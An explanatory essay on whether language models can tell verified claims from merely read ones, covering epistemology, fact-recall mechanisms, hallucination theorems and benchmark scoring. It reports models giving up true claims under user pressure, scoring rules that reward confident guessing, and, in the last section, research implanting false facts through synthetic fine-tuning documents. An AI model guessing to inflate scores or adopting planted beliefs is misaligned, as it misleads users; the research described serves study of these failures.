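# Whether neural networks can tell learned data from verified knowledge and tie their outputs to physical reality

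## What it means to know something, to have read it, and to be connected to it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. People ask these models about medicine, law, history and physics, but the documents the models learn from mix measurements and proofs with hearsay, fiction and error, usually without showing which claims anyone has checked. Computer scientists and philosophers therefore ask whether a network can tell verified claims from those that merely appeared in its data, and whether anything ties its outputs to the physical world. They draw on epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and on experiments that examine the inner workings of networks.

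### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. As Hila (2024) describes in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, …, and constant b produces f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), which becomes an input for the next layer.

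A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. After the words "at sea level water boils at", a well-trained network puts most of the probability on "100". The training procedure compares the probabilities with the piece that came next, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

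Developers train language models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Post-training then shapes its answers. Developers may train it further on selected examples, reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that a program confirms are correct. A finished product usually contains more than the network. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and web access, so it can look up information that the network alone could not supply.

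Weights hold what the network has learned, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers the units produce while processing an input. If a user types "suppose we are on a mountain where water boils at 85°C" and then asks about cooking eggs, the new figure affects the activations and probably the answer, but the weights still hold whatever they held before about water's boiling point at sea level.

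### Reading a claim and measuring it

A pupil can learn that water boils at 100°C at sea level by reading it in a textbook, or by heating a pan of water and watching a thermometer climb and then settle near 100 while the water boils. If water boiled at 90°C, the thermometer would settle near 90, but a textbook whose author copied the figure from another book would repeat that book's figure, right or wrong. A claim counts as verified if it has passed a test like the thermometer reading, whose result depends on how the world is. In mathematics, a valid proof takes the place of the measurement.

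Even the boiling point of water is hard to measure. In 1776 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, appointed a committee to standardize thermometry. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) recounts that the finest instruments of the time gave boiling points several degrees Fahrenheit apart. Air pressure explained part of the spread, which is why the claim that water boils at 100°C needs the words "at sea level". In *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls it a myth that pure water always boils at 100°C even under normal pressure, because the temperature varies by several degrees with the vessel and by about ten if the dissolved air is first removed. IAPWS, the international association for the properties of water and steam, gives the figure as 99.974°C and accepts 100 as an adequate approximation for most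 practical uses. The familiar claim is therefore nearly true under conditions that most people leave out when they repeat it, so counting how often it appears in print would not reveal those conditions.

### What philosophers require for knowledge

Discussions of knowledge usually start from a three-part definition, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) remarks that the definition's critics were mainly the ones who spelled it out. A person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Nobody knows that water boils at 50°C at sea level, because that is false. Someone who read the correct figure, 100°C, but disbelieved it does not know it either. Someone who came to believe that figure by rolling dice has a true belief without justification. Justification in this sense does not require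 a person to have argued for the belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten but would not know how to defend it.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith picked at random. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is justified and true, yet almost no one would call it knowledge. Bertrand Russell had earlier made the same point with the example of someone who checks a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right. Similarly, a cook who trusts a thermometer jammed at 100°C would have a true belief about the temperature of a pan of boiling water without knowing it.

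Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition requires that if P were false, S would not believe P, which rules out the jammed thermometer. Most epistemologists now reject this as a requirement on all knowledge. It implies that a man can know he has hands and yet not know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. But the condition still describes very well what a good test does.

In the simplest version of reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that usually gets things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) treats a 1979 paper on justification by Alvin Goldman as the turning point, and notes that David Armstrong had already compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. The theory suits machines because it does not require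 the knower to cite reasons, but critics object to this feature. Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. Norman comes to believe through clairvoyance that the President is in New York. BonJour held that this belief is unjustified, however reliable its source.

Hila draws a similar distinction for language models. They reliably transmit information that other people have already justified, and so approximate reliabilist justification, but they lack a reflective grasp of the grounds for that information. How reliable they are depends on how one describes the process. "Answering from the weights" may be almost perfectly reliable for the boiling point of water but unreliable for that of a compound mentioned in only three papers. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it casts doubt on any single verdict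 about whether "the model" is reliable.

People also learn from testimony, which is what others tell them in speech or in print. According to *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018), most philosophers think it may be the only way to acquire anything like the breadth of knowledge people credit themselves with. The reason, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), is that no individual has the time or the means to master every subject. Few of the people who know the boiling point of water, for example, have measured it. Having read a claim therefore does not by itself rule out knowing it. If it did, most of what people know about history, medicine and geography would not count as knowledge.

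Philosophers disagree about what else a reader needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons for trusting the source that don't ultimately rest on testimony. The pupil at the stove has a few such reasons. A network that has only received text would seem to have none. A standard objection to reductionism is that its requirement also appears to disqualify a three-year-old who believes her parents. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, let hearers believe what others tell them unless they have reason for doubt, and some add that hearers must stay alert for such reasons. By that standard, whether a network knows what it has read would depend on how it handles signs that a source is unreliable.

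A speaker may pass on knowledge without having it. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches human evolution from the textbook without believing it. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know about evolution even though their teacher does not. Philosophers who think testimony can transmit knowledge but not create it have to reject this conclusion. If Lackey is right, a person could learn the boiling point of water from a language model that knows nothing.

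### Three separate questions

To ask whether a network "knows" that water boils at 100°C is to ask several things at once. They come apart as follows.

- Can it tell true claims from false ones? Something in the network or its behaviour would have to differ between "water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "water boils at 50°C at sea level".
- Can it tell claims that someone has checked from claims it has merely read? For that it would need some trace of how a claim was established, or a way to run a check itself.
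- Is it connected to the things it speaks of? Its word "water" would have to be about water, and for questions about a particular pan, something in that pan would have to affect the answer.

A system can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose a network rates 100°C as the true boiling point of water and 50°C as false because 100°C fits everything else it has read about cooking, steam engines and chemistry. It might rate an untested but correct claim about water just as highly. Its ratings would then separate true claims from false ones without showing which claims had been checked by measurement.

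A laboratory ledger can separate checked claims from unchecked ones and still be wrong. A careful clerk in 1776 might mark each entry "measured" or "copied", but enter a boiling point from a thermometer that reads three degrees too high. The entry would be correctly marked "measured", but the temperature would be wrong. A physical connection to something is also different from the ability to assess claims about it. An electric kettle has a closer connection to water than any book does, because steam heats a metal strip that bends and opens the switch, but the kettle cannot assess a sentence.

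A model trained only on text is in nearly the opposite position to the kettle. It can state the boiling point of water and work out that pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, but everything it has learned about water came from people's descriptions. Whether its words can still be about water is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. A causal path does at least run from water to the model's answer, through the people who measured the boiling point, wrote it down and copied it from one another. No such path runs from the kettle now on the stove, and wide reading doesn't help with questions about the present. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) quotes a commercial model that, in October 2024, gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and conceded, when the user objected, that it had no access to real-time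 data.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

The three-part definition makes belief a condition of knowledge, so anyone who denies that models have beliefs can conclude that they lack knowledge. DeVilling holds that language models have no beliefs or intentions, only "knowledge-like functional states", meaning that they produce text that tracks patterns in the training data and that users treat as informative. He still thinks it is fair to judge the outputs as knowledge claims and to ask whether the system had grounds for them.

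Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603. He gets that and most of the other questions right because he once learned the answers and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. A model that gives correct answers while disclaiming any knowledge looks rather like Albert. Other philosophers reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he is too unsure to know.

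On the rival view, a state counts as a belief because of its role in producing behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version, in which saying that a model believes something no more implies a human-like belief than saying the same of a dog does. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions for attributing beliefs to models, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A single confident answer about the boiling point would not meet them, because the state behind it would also have to fit with the model's other states and guide what the model does.

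Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put part of this to the test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision their formula is

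logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). In words, the higher the degree of belief, the likelier the decision, along a curve of fixed shape. If a model's answers had no common source, a value of z inferred from some of them would be useless for predicting the others.

The predictions worked well for the most capable models, ranking cases in the right order with a score between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. They worked much less well for weaker models. Wording also affected the stronger models less. For someone who maximises expected gain, an instruction to act if the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to the offer of a bet at 2:1. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest largely did not show this difference. This is good evidence of coherence but not of truth, since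 a model that consistently acted as if water boiled at 80°C could do just as well on the test. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call z a belief.

Their work also bears on where such a belief would reside. They had two of the models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which reasoning text preceded them. Part of what one would call the model's belief therefore formed during the conversation and was not already stored in the weights.

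Conversation can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for commitments that models would keep under pressure, as most people would keep "2 + 2 = 4" even against an argument they could not answer. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five such claims, offering no new evidence against any of them. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship and trust. Others gave up the claim that the Earth is round after the user pointed out that they could not personally verify their scientific sources. Several of the newer models held out longer, but the group as a whole did not reliably keep the claims. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims did not work as core beliefs under the conditions they tested.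 The experiment shows that models can abandon such claims under pressure, but not how often they do or whether they would have abandoned less central claims sooner.

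## What training on text stores, and why false statements follow

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Suppose texts x come from a distribution p, which reflects how often each text occurs in the training material, and the model gives each text the probability p̂(x). The loss is then

L(p̂) = the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p.

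A model builds a text one piece at a time, so p̂(x) is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive piece, and −log p̂(x) is a sum with one term per piece. With natural logarithms, a piece with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a piece with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and a piece with probability 1/100 adds 4.6.

The formula contains the text and the model's probabilities, but no term for whether a text is true or whether anyone has checked it. Suppose ten sentences in the corpus begin "at sea level water boils at", and nine continue with 100 and one with 90. A model that gives 100 a probability of 0.9 and 90 a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on the next piece, the lowest possible. A model that gives the correct figure 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has a loss of 0.47, so further training would move the probability of 100 back towards 0.9. Training would have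 the same effect if nine writers had copied their figure from one book and the tenth had used a thermometer. If the nine had copied 90, the model would learn to give the wrong figure a probability of 0.9.

Learning what is true can still lower the loss indirectly. The boiling points of water at different altitudes follow from a few physical regularities, and a network that captures these can predict many texts, whereas unrelated mistakes have less in common. A trained network may therefore represent true and false claims differently, even though the loss formula does not directly reward it for doing so.

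### How a stored fact reaches the answer

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that represents each piece of text, or token, as a long list of numbers called a vector. Each layer adds two updates to every token's vector. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) update processes each vector on its own.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how facts pass through these layers in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). They then switched off parts of the computation and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In most cases, the models recalled the fact in three steps.

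1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the subject, here "Music", with information about Beats Music.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
3. In the upper layers, attention draws the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the subject's vector and into the last position.

Geva and colleagues examined what the first step adds by translating the subject's vector into words with the same operation that produces the model's output. For "Iron Man", the top words included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The MLPs add many associations, some of them misleading. The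 words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok.

Blocking attention from the last position to the relation's tokens reduced the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens, in somewhat later layers, reduced it by up to 60%. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top word. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it from many candidates.

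Later work found more variety. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLPs in the GPT and LLaMA families, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models. A fact also doesn't seem to have a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through for two newer models to recall a fact, and found that the set often skipped layers and differed from fact to fact. For facts that change over time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes in four models. The year in the question can shape the subject's vector or act directly on the last position, and most questions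 involve both routes.

Researchers also disagree about what the MLPs do. A common account treats their weights as a lookup table, which would have to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe an alternative in which each subject's initial vector already contains its attributes, superimposed, and a small MLP selects the one needed to answer the question. They trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes, froze its MLP, and supplied subject vectors for new pairings. The MLP retrieved the new attributes without further training, so it had learned how to select attributes rather than memorising the original pairs. The experiment was small and artificial, and large models may combine both methods.

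On all of these accounts, recall produces an attribute that training has associated with the subject. No step checks the attribute against a measurement or a source, and the same process can produce false answers.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

False sentences in the corpus cause some errors, but a base model can be expected to make errors even if its corpus contains no false sentences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved this for any model that fits a distribution of texts, whether or not it generates text one word at a time.

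They consider a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Every training text is valid, and so is "I don't know". The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E. The proof relates this rate to a yes-or-no task that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items in this task are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for the task: count a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test items this classifier gets wrong, then

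err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors greatly outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the probability that the classifier accepts a text generated by the model and the probability that it accepts a text drawn from p.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. The test gives these half the probability they have in p, so doubling their contribution to err_iiv gives the share of p below the threshold. The model generates texts from this region with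 at least that probability minus δ. The valid texts there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Everything else the model generates there is an error, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all accepted texts by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, and a network flexible enough to make that change would normally learn it.

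Kalai and colleagues' main example is birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the corpus, a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, leaving aside "I don't know" for now. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The classifier accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A blind guess has an error rate of 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

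How often a model faces such a question depends on how many birthdays its corpus leaves out, and one can estimate this from the corpus itself. Alan Turing devised the method, which takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once as an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20 of every 100 birthday mentions in a corpus concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are missing. For arbitrary facts of this kind, with N training examples and a share sr that occur once, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

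err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With sr at 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%, and it approaches about 19.5% as N grows. With only a million examples, the third term alone lowers the minimum by almost 12 percentage points. The errors need not concern the birthdays that appear once, because a model could remember every date in its corpus and still produce this error rate on the people it had never read about.

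A base model could therefore still make false statements even if experts had verified every sentence in its training corpus. The corpus would leave some things out, and the model would fill those gaps with text of the right form. Adding examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model produces such answers about as often as they appear in its training text, not specifically when it hasn't learned the answer.

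The theorem covers only part of the problem. It correctly predicts that models will rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. But models are notorious for inventing academic references, although publications also tend to appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work, that models may represent this information poorly, since a network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3, which receives the word in chunks of several letters, answered 2 or 3. A related model that first spelled the word out found the single D.

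Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a more fragile predecessor of the theorem in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound weakens as the corpus grows, until it rules out nothing. A second form avoids this but needs an extra assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts.

### Models that make no errors

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The model gives that answer with probability 1, while the training text contains it only occasionally, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. A model that repeats texts picked at random from an error-free corpus also never makes an error. If 20% of what p could produce is missing from the corpus, this model never generates any of it, so δ is about 0.2. That cancels the error rate of nearly 20% that the bound would otherwise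 imply.

Both models avoid errors by failing at the task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of texts, including texts outside the corpus. The bound therefore applies to models that generalise and remain calibrated. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models of this kind. A system built from a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

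Between these extremes, a model can make fewer errors if it is somewhat miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this trade-off in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the error rate did not reach 100%.

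Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut the rate of false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. The result is evidence against the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. But repetition makes false claims more prominent too, and the method worked here because every training record was correct. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for its journal, so it is not a wholly independent check on their theory.

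A model that is free to abstain still has to remember which facts it has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory can lead to confident errors even without the calibration assumption. They imagine a finite list of arbitrary facts, all of which the model sees in training, and let it treat every other statement as false. Its only job is to recognise what is on the list. When the facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, the memory needed for n facts is approximately

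n · KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits,

where μ_K and μ_N describe how the model's confidence is spread over facts and over non-facts, and KL is a standard measure of how different two distributions are. A model that accepts every fact but also a share ε of the non-facts needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Accepting 1% of non-facts thus takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10. In this limit, no finite number of bits per fact brings the share down to zero.

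Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, the most efficient solution under the logarithmic loss is to give high confidence to every fact, rather than forget some facts or be unsure about all of them. The model gives each non-fact either no confidence or exactly the confidence it gives to facts. They observed this tendency in small transformers that learned random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books.

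This result is more discouraging than the Kalai theorem for anyone hoping to use a model's confidence to separate knowledge from error. A model that guesses a birthday can spread its probability over 365 dates, which shows its uncertainty. In Guo and Li's optimal solution, some false statements get the same score as true ones, so no threshold could separate them. But the result concerns patternless facts under an idealised limit on memory, and does not apply to claims like the boiling point of water, which connect to much else that a model has learned.

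### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors, because a finished model does not have to match the distribution of its training text. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards. Kalai and colleagues then offer an explanation for why post-training has not made models abstain more often.

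Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that evaluations affect which models and training methods developers choose, rather than directly causing hallucinations.

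The 2026 version, published in *Nature* in April, uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, with no instructions on how wrong answers would be scored. The table shows their results and what their scores would be under different penalties for wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
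| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, each error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, each error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. If a full point were deducted per error, both models would score lower than a system that answered nothing.

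Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. Their suggested instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is q, the expected score of answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. With t at zero there is no penalty, and the model should always guess. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams, and developers can also build them into the rewards used in training. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the test should announce the penalty, and that the most prominent existing benchmarks should adopt it, since developers can easily ignore a separate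 test for hallucination.

When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and reached 21.8% accuracy, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower score on the ordinary test had come from abstaining, not from a lack of knowledge.

The *Nature* version also tests four more capable models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. On the ordinary test, this precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the precaution raised every model's average score, from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question for Gemini. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution,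 even though they had been told the rule. They were more confident than their accuracy justified, so changing the scoring rule does not by itself correct overconfidence.

### Objections to the scoring proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to an ordinary question, so a model that abstains well when the stakes are specified in a test may not do so in everyday use. The right threshold also depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm but a wrong load limit for a lift could be dangerous.

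Wei Xing, in an article on *ScienceAlert*, objects that commercial incentives work against the proposal. Users want confident answers to every question, and working out how certain an answer is takes more computation than giving one. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of both but not remove the difference. If Xing is right, a better benchmark would not be enough, because a company could lose customers by doing well on it. Three of the four researchers behind the proposal work or have worked at OpenAI, which faces these incentives.

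Researchers also have little direct evidence of how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, but do not separate them by experiment. To separate them, it proposes comparing how a model answers questions about obscure works that exist with how it answers questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The SimpleQA results show that instructions about scoring can change how often a model abstains, but not that accuracy-based benchmarks caused it to guess.

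Abstention can also suppress correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that unless a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones very well, eliminating its errors means withholding much correct information too. Calibration alone does not solve this problem. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, reports 60% confidence in every answer, and gets 600 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish the 600 correct answers from the 400 wrong ones. A confidence threshold of 50% would let through all 1,000 answers, including the errors, while a threshold of 75% would withhold them all, including the correct ones.

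## Whether networks keep track of where a claim came from

People who cannot check a claim often judge it by its source. A language model could do something similar. Documents contain clues to their reliability, such as a journal's name or a web address, and claims from a careful source usually agree with other texts more than claims from a careless one do. A network that learned more from careful sources would therefore predict those other texts better. It could learn more from them without recording which source each claim came from.

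### Learning to trust a tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for this behaviour by fine-tuning a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights (training it further on a smaller set of texts). They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random strings that served as aliases. Some training texts were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers that used the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Every definition began with a tag that stood for its source. The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

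The training had two stages.

1. The model saw definitions of 1,000 aliases with a "reliable" tag and 1,000 with an "unreliable" tag, along with questions and answers about all of them. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.
2. The model saw 320 new definitions with each tag, but no questions. All the new definitions were correct, so only the tag gave the model a reason to treat them differently.

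When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for learning more from one tag than from the other. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the network learned from later text. They describe the differences, averaged over 20 runs, as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

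One result doesn't fit the pattern. When the model was asked the direct question about names, definitions with a tag it had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. When half the definitions with each tag were correct, the tags did not affect what the model learned. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong, the model absorbed the few wrong definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than the few correct ones with the unreliable tag.

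The network does not seem to have stored which tag went with which alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe on the network's activations from questions about an alias, and the probe could not identify the tag that the definition had carried unless the definitions put the alias before the tag. In that order, the network has to predict the tag from the alias during training, which may be why it stored the link. A failed probe is only weak evidence that information is missing, but this result suggests that a network can learn less from a bad source without being able to trace a particular claim back to it.

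Networks retain some information about when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that after several rounds of fine-tuning, the average activations for the material from each round lay along a straight line in the order of training. That order does not show who made a claim or whether anyone had checked it.

### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues examined what a model does when a large body of text supports a falsehood. They implanted 24 false facts of four classes, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

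| Class | Example of a false fact | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
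| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic science |

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this into about 40,000 documents of some 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in the prompt and editing the weights directly.

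One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) rather than the usual 350°F (177°C). A model could learn only to repeat the number, so Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the temperature but didn't mention it. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. The fine-tuned models generally used the implanted facts in these tasks, although less often when the facts were egregious, while editing the weights directly mostly failed.

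Models also gave answers consistent with a fact when it was stated in the prompt, but those answers changed when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced agreement with facts from the prompt but only slightly reduced agreement with facts from the fine-tuning documents. In a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, the fine-tuned models often tried to persuade the other model.

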